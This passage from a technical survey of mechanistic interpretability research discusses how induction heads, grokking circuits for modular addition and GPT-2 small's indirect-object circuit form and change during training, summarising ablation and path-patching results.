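| OLMoE L3H15 | duplicate token | duplicate token | −3.2 |
| Three Pythia heads together | induction | attention sink | +0.3 |

Ablating the three Pythia heads at the early checkpoint lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. As sinks, they now copy from a position unrelated to A or B, so removing them no longer makes a difference. A duplicate-token head still finds where A occurred before, which is useful for working out what came next. Xu describes this as one step of induction, but the standard two-head mechanism has no separate head for that step. The ablations also do not show which later heads use the result, so it is unclear exactly how L6H1 contributes.

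These effects are small in absolute terms because the final models copied correctly on only about 4 to 5 per cent of the random sequences. Xu therefore compared each ablation with ablations of random heads from the same layers, and ablating L6H1 or L3H15 had a clearly larger effect. Only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. Each model comes from a single training run, so another run might well lose different heads.

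The overlap of 0.29 in OLMoE therefore overstates how much of the circuit was replaced during training. The screen counts L6H1 as lost, although that head only changed function, and it never counts L3H15. In all three models, heads that became attention sinks remained sinks.

How a model grows can also affect how long its induction heads last. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter models that gained layers during training by copying existing ones. Most of the strongest induction heads in the final models descended from early ones.

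### The same steps, carried out by different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already seen heads join and leave other circuits, but they emphasised what stays the same. They used EAP-IG to find circuits at 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were identifying an indirect object, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, continuing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

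Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after similar amounts of text, and the attention heads involved appeared at about the time the model learned the task or just before. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as another head started. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

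Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the method had changed along with the heads, but only for the indirect object task, in which a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The final circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John". At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads that currently filled each role and used path patching to measure their share of the total effect at that step. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

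This is compatible with Xu's result because Xu tracked particular heads, whereas Tigges and colleagues tracked the roles that heads play. If one name-mover head stops copying names and another starts, the overlap between the early and late circuits falls, but the share of the effect due to name-mover heads can stay the same. The substitution works as long as the new head writes to a subspace that the later heads read. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components make up for one that stops working, may help keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

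"The same algorithm" here means only that the same types of head account for most of the effect, so the test could miss a change in how one type works. The evidence also comes from a single task and a single model family. Still, it suggests that the stages in the pipeline picture are at best roles that different heads fill at different times, so a list of heads describes only one checkpoint.

### Text that speeds induction up or slows it down

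Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the formation of induction heads back to particular pieces of training text. They used influence functions, which estimate how some property of a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Here the property is f, a head's induction score:

influence of sample z = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample and ∇f is the gradient of the head's score, both taken only over that head's weights. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse turns the sample's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would change if the sample counted more in training. A positive influence means that this change should strengthen the head.

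To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all versions, so the influential samples mainly changed how fast the heads formed.

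As one would expect for induction, many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and repeated meaningless strings. More surprisingly, these samples were spread evenly through the training data rather than clustered around the sudden rise in induction scores. Influential samples from earlier or later steps also worked when the researchers moved them into the period of the rise, and the scores still rose when they excluded a random 95 per cent of the samples in that period from training. No special batch of text seems to trigger the change. This fits the finding in small models that steady learning of several interdependent parts can produce a sudden drop in the loss.

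But the same text can have different effects at different times in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured influence by varying a model's weights slightly around a checkpoint and checking whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to strengthen as early as step 128, seemed to peak at about 30,000 steps and then weakened.

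They also trained a model with 3 million parameters several times, each time giving such tokens four times their usual weight for a different 500 steps. Without any extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it had little effect on when they formed, and between steps 4,000 and 5,500 it made them form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. This is consistent with the even spread that Chen and colleagues found, because their experiment varied where in the training data the samples came from but used them all in the same period. Lee and colleagues varied when the tokens had extra weight.

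### What models learn when training suppresses copying

Chen and colleagues also found that strengthening induction heads improved in-context learning and weakening them made it worse. They took this as causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning. However, they measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between early and late tokens, and Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that this drop mainly reflects copying.

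Şahin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models without directly rewarding them for copying. They left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had occurred together earlier in the text. In "the Dursleys … the Dursleys", for example, correctly completing the second name does not reduce the loss. This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens, but the repeated text remained in the models' input.

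Copying fell sharply. At step 5,000, the model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5 per cent, so the loss of training signal alone does not explain the fall. During training, only 1 of the model's 128 heads ever put more than 80 per cent of its attention on the token to copy, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

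The researchers then tried 34 tasks that call for an answer beyond the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". In some of these tasks, the right answer for one item can also appear as the answer to an earlier example, so a model can succeed by copying it. They therefore tested the models with and without such examples:

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed |
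|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example has the same answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with suppressed copying did about as well as the ordinary model on the standard version and better on the stricter one. Both models began to learn these tasks at similar times, although only the ordinary one had a sudden rise in induction. On the three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent when no example shared the answer, so it apparently got most of its answers by copying. The ordinary model also showed a sudden improvement in how much its loss dropped between early and late tokens, but this disappeared when the researchers measured the drop only on tokens that copying cannot predict.

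These results count against the idea that induction heads are a building block for in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that the heads cause the improvement that the researchers measured, but much of that improvement was in copying. A strong induction circuit can appear before another ability without being part of it.

The training did not remove copying altogether, so a weak tendency to copy could still play some role. Part of this tendency may come from the random starting weights. When the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the strongest later head put 12.2 per cent of its attention on the token to copy, up from 7.6 per cent. Accuracy on many of the 34 tasks was also low, so harder kinds of in-context learning could depend more on induction. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed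 similar trends.

### Carrying the circuit into a second round of training

Developers often train a model in stages on different data. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an induction circuit from one stage is still useful in the next. They trained a model with 127 million parameters on up to 100 million words, then replaced its tokenizer and reset the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and the matrix that converts the final vectors to scores. They kept only the layers in between for a second stage of training on English.

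After 10 million words of the second stage, models whose first stage was in English had up to 45 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) than models with a random start. A first stage in German lowered perplexity by 35 per cent and one in Turkish by 37 per cent, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English. A first stage on an artificial language of matching brackets did not produce induction heads and lowered perplexity by only 11 per cent.

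The circuit also stayed in the same attention heads. In three second-stage runs from the same English-trained model, the sets of induction heads had an average overlap of 0.83, and the heads common to all three were the ones from the first stage. Three runs that started from the same random layers had no induction heads in common.

To find out how much the circuit itself contributed, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English-trained model into a random one. They also did the reverse, replacing those parts of the trained model with new random weights. After 30 million words of the second stage, the models retained these shares of the full benefit:

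| Parts | Copied into a random model | Replaced in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| 2 previous-token and 4 induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and those 6 heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads work well only together with the first layer because they depend on its MLP block. This block writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use that vector for both their queries and their keys. The match between queries and keys then no longer depends on the text, and the model's encoding of relative position directs attention one token back. Searching only for heads with the right attention patterns would miss the MLP block.

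The researchers also built the circuit by hand in a random model, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. The hand-built circuit gave 102 per cent of the benefit, so the circuit's function was enough to explain the head start.

The advantage shrank once models with a random start formed their own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. By 300 million words it was about 1 per cent, within the noise between runs, and the best model from the bracket language was slightly ahead. The whole experiment used far less text than the billions of tokens over which Xu and Tigges and colleagues saw heads change roles. So an induction circuit can survive a change of vocabulary in the same heads and still lose some of those heads later in a long training run.

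## Modular addition: a circuit that replaces memorisation

Memorised word pairs slowed the induction circuit down in small models, but a general method can replace memorisation long after a model has fitted its training data. Researchers call this grokking. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in two-layer transformers, whose accuracy on unseen examples often jumped long after their accuracy on the training examples was perfect. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some then suspected only transformers grok, until others observed grokking in other kinds of network.

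In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such model learns. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. The model is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and it outputs the answer at the equals sign. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

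### Addition by rotation

The trained model turns numbers into angles. Adding angles on a circle drops full turns automatically, just as addition modulo 113 drops multiples of 113. The model does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, each increase of 1 in the number turns the angle by

w = 2πk / 113

The embedding matrix, which converts each token to a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

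cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The last step needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate answer c. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

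At frequency 14, each unit is a turn of 44.6°, so 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1° after dropping full turns. For 50 + 80, the first identity gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle of 17.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° away from 17, so it scores 0.998. The model therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights, three of the candidates for 50 + 80 score as follows:

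| Frequency | 17 (right) | 18 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The five waves peak together only at the right answer, 17. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which tie because each is 16 away from 17.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the model. A sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits over all pairs and candidates. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in activity. In ablation tests, removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the output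 weights read from the MLP block raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

The circuit has ordered stages, as the pipeline picture requires, but it runs them at five frequencies in parallel and adds the results. Its natural parts are patterns across many neurons, so a search over whole heads and MLP blocks would not separate them.

### Gradual growth behind a sudden jump

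Once Nanda and colleagues understood the final mechanism, they looked for it at earlier checkpoints using two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. They took the idea from Barak and colleagues, who had used theory to choose what to measure on a different task, and based their own measures on their analysis of the trained model.

Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies and a constant are kept in its logits. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It is low if the model can get the training answers from memory, and it rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit.

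| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training and test losses stayed almost flat for 8,000 epochs, although the model was changing how it produced the training answers. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the circuit was already in place and the memorised answers were disappearing.

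*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model that helps to explain the delay. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the general circuit adds G to the logit of the right answer and memorisation adds M to the logit of some wrong one. The network is right only if G is larger than M. If G rises from 0 to 5 while M falls from 10 to 6, the answer is still wrong. It becomes right when G reaches 6 and M falls to 5. If most unseen pairs cross this threshold at about the same time, test accuracy jumps even though G and M both change smoothly.

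Researchers can compute restricted loss only after training, because it depends on the frequencies the network ends up using. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures usually have this limitation. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot use their measures to predict when the jump will happen.

### Why the general circuit wins

Memorisation already gives the right answer for every training pair, so it is not obvious why training should replace it. Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With less of it, their models took much longer to grok, and with no weight decay or other regularisation they did not grok at all. Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory. The loss has two parts:

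loss = prediction loss + (α / 2) · P²

P is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits lower the prediction loss by making the model more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which increase the weight-decay penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. If memorisation requires a norm of 30 to produce a given logit and the general circuit requires 20, the penalties are 450α and 200α. Training can then lower the loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening memorisation.

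Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn, since otherwise there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all pairs and another that was correct only on the training pairs. Each table's strength was the product of two learned numbers, so a small starting value made it grow slowly, much as in the toy example for the induction circuit. When the general table was slower but more efficient, the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

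The theory can be tested by varying the amount of training data. Memorisation needs a larger norm as the training set grows, because it has to store each new pair, while the general circuit handles new pairs without any change. There should therefore be a critical training set size above which the general circuit becomes more efficient than memorisation.

Varma and colleagues measured the two circuits separately. They trained some models on random labels, which a model can only memorise. They trained others on large training sets and kept those in which over 95 per cent of the logits' norm came from the trigonometric circuit. As the training set grew, memorisation did need a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, but the general circuit did not. However, the parameter norm varied a lot between random starts, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

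The theory also predicted that grokking could go backwards, which the researchers called ungrokking. They trained models on all pairs and then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, the models returned to memorising, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The change occurred sharply at a certain subset size, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as the theory predicted. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but this subset contained only pairs the models had already seen.

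Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Under the theory, training can then end with either one circuit dominating or a mixture of the two with middling test accuracy, called semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues trained 200 models on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended in such a mixture. In one example, test accuracy settled at 83 per cent. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, since the theory allowed either outcome, but it is hard to explain if a model must use only one circuit or the other.

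The main problem is that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it happens more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may mildly favour solutions with small weights. They also do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

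Independent evidence of a shift in weight norm comes from sparse parity, a task in which a network has to determine whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that as the network grokked, a small group of neurons quickly grew in norm and came to dominate its predictions, while the others slowly shrank. They describe a competition between two largely distinct subnetworks, a dense one that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well. Their findings fit the idea of separate parts better than the modular addition results do, because Nanda and colleagues separated memorisation from the circuit by frequency in the logits, without assigning each to its own neurons.

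### Clocks, pizzas and the question of universality

Early results suggested that different networks can learn different circuits for modular addition, even though it should be an easy case for the universality claim, which holds that similar circuits form in different networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) gave the name "the Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and argued that networks with a very similar structure often use another method, the Pizza.

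Both methods place a and b on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, while the Pizza simply adds the two points as vectors. With x = wa and y = wb, the horizontal part of the sum is

cos x + cos y = 2 · cos((x − y) / 2) · cos((x + y) / 2)

and the vertical part has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. The direction of the sum therefore depends on a + b, apart from a possible half turn, so later neurons can work out the answer from it. But its length depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. At frequency 14, the vector for 50 + 80 has a length of 1.26. For 67 + 63, which also gives 17, the two points are almost opposite each other and the length is only 0.03. This frequency then contributes almost nothing, and the model has to rely on others. A Clock would give a length of 1 for both pairs.

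Zhong and colleagues could change which method a network learned by changing its width or the strength of its attention. At the lowest strength, attention was uniform, so each head could only average its inputs, which favours the Pizza. At the highest, the network could learn where to attend as usual. The switch between methods was sharp. Many networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. If this is right, a small change in architecture can produce a different algorithm even for a task this simple.

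In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the trained networks differ. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues, grouped neurons with the same frequency rather than studying them one at a time, and looked at how the group's inputs varied over all pairs. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. The neurons' activity in both also depended on the distance between a and b, which was supposed to be the mark of a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

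Their proof assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and that the positions of these waves have the same distribution for both numbers. They report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions. This correction doesn't affect the circles, the small set of frequencies or the final sum of cosines. The disagreement is about the middle step, where the network combines the two angles.

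*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all the variants, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

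Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still approximately narrows down the answer. At frequency 14, the numbers nearest to 17 on the circle are 9 and 25, then 1 and 33. At frequency 35, the nearest are 59 and 88. Neurons at each frequency respond to such a group of neighbours, and adding their scores picks out the number that is in the right group at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by over a tenth of the maximum score.

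In their experiments, networks with one to four layers, with or without attention, fitted this description but differed in detail. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all 56 possible frequencies, while deeper networks or those with a learned embedding use far fewer. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, arranges the pairs on a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. Universality therefore seems to hold for the general strategy but not for the circuit's exact parts and connections.

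The waves may also come more from the task than from gradient descent. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with a different algorithm, and the weights again formed waves.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about other kinds of group multiplication. A group is a set with a reversible operation that combines any two elements, such as the numbers 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113, or the reorderings of a list, combined by applying one after the other. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn all such tasks by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Rotation by an angle is the simplest case. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) then examined networks trained under identical conditions to combine reorderings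 of a list, and found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset, for example, might contain all the reorderings that move the first item to third place.

McCracken and colleagues side with the second account, since their approximate cosets include exact ones as a special case. But they tested only modular addition, and their extension to all groups is a conjecture. The two teams read different algorithms from networks trained in the same way, even though the task is small enough to check every possible input.

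### Circuits as units of selection

The efficiency account resembles natural selection. Several circuits can fit the training data, and gradient descent strengthens the ones that lower the loss most for their weight norm, while weight decay shrinks the rest. Pope (2022) had already proposed in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits.

The related lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by Frankle and Carbin in 2018, holds that a large network with random starting weights contains small subnetworks that happen to start with good weights and can learn the task about as well as the full network when trained alone. Training a large network would then partly consist of finding and strengthening these subnetworks. The induction heads in the handwritten-character task fit this to some extent, because the head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full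 model.

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), a blogger writing as CarolusRenniusVitellius describes giving up the view that "circuit Darwinism", the idea that training selects among circuits, is basically right and only needs a formal way to tell circuits apart. The essay argues that telling circuits apart is the main problem, because the theory makes very different predictions depending on what exactly counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. It suggests first looking for parts of a network that training selects together, then defining circuits from those.

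In modular addition, it is unclear whether the five frequencies are one circuit or five. The model adds their scores to get a safe margin, which suggests one circuit, but each frequency can find the answer alone and a model might gain or lose them separately, which suggests five. Varma and colleagues lean towards the second view when they guess that models with several plateaus in test accuracy are strengthening one general circuit after another. On that view, the frequencies compete for weight norm even though they produce the answer together.

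Varma and colleagues could measure efficiency without settling this because they trained separate models that only memorised or only generalised. A language model cannot be split up as easily, because its circuits for spelling, grammar and arithmetic each lower the loss a little and none fits the training data alone. Efficiency is therefore less well defined for language models, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge.

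## Indirect object identification: a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text, so a circuit for any one task shares the model with everything else it does. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit that identifies indirect objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A simple way to get the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

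The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of them. It gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent, since other words, such as "the", can also come next.

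The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The count is 28 in some conference abstracts, but the paper lists 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where "John" occurred before |
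| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where "John" occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last "to" | names, in varying proportions | a higher logit for "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

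The circuit contains all three kinds of composition between heads. The previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys (K-composition). The duplicate-token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values (V-composition), and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries (Q-composition).

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, repeatedly looking for heads that directly affect the ones they had already found. They used path patching, which requires a second sentence without the information the task depends on. For this sentence, they used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing indicates which one is the answer.

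To test whether a head h directly affects some receiver r, such as the query of a later head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, holding every head at its original output except h, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Record what r would now receive.
3. Run it on the original sentence once more, changing only r's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

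Step 2 recomputes the MLP blocks between h and r, so a "direct" effect may pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads.

The researchers also used the three-name sentences to compute the averages for ablation. In an early version, they averaged over the ordinary test sentences, in which a name always occurs twice, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads then seemed to have little effect.

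The first receiver was the residual stream at the last "to", just before the model computes its logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at various names through each head's W_OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The other two heads passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

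The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task, so they concentrated on the queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 clearly affected them. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. They put about half of their attention on the second "John". The heads that most affected the S-inhibition heads' values at that position were 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9.

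Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first. Both pairs show the same patterns on repeated random tokens, which identifies the first pair as duplicate-token heads and the second as induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys then led to the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" versions of their classes because their attention patterns are less clear.

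### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Using new names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. The logit differences in the original sentence were:

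| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Inverting it alone is enough to make the model prefer "John".

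The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with the names in different positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop.

This was surprising because induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, which here would be "went". This circuit instead uses the position where they found the earlier "John", not the word that followed it. The heads still pass the usual test for induction heads on random tokens, so passing that test does not fully establish what a head does in a particular circuit. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output encodes the position.

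*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) broke the output of the attention layers down into features and found that the position signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". That is enough to tell the two names apart in sentences of the form "Mary and John", and it is simpler than the distance between the two occurrences of the name, which Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode. The signal cannot be the number of words since the start of the text, because patching from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57.

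If this part of the circuit is a pipeline, removing the signal at the second "John" should stop the model from finding the answer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports such a test, which removed a small set of directions from the residual stream. Removing them at the second "John" lowered GPT-2 small's score to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-2 Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 still scored between 0.76 and 0.88, and fell close to chance only when the signal at the last word was also removed. In these larger models, some of the information seems to reach the last word by another route, although removing a larger set of directions at one position was enough to bring several of them close to chance.

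### How much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains

With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of it. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, and would be the better account if faithfulness were the only criterion.

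The larger circuit does better on the completeness test. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model, choosing either random sets or one whole class at a time. The larger circuit stayed close to the model, while the smaller one often did much worse than the model. The researchers then searched greedily for sets of heads whose removal makes the circuit and the model differ, adding one head at a time. They found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, nearly as large as the whole effect they wanted to explain, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these sets mix classes, they do not identify a particular missing part.

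For minimality, every head had to matter after the removal of some set of other heads. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the original 3.56, although some only just met that mark. The same experiments show how much the circuit depends on each class:

| Removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.10 |
| All S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
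| All duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| All induction heads | 0.97 |
| Both previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |

The name movers produce the answer, yet the circuit copes best without them, because the backup heads remain.

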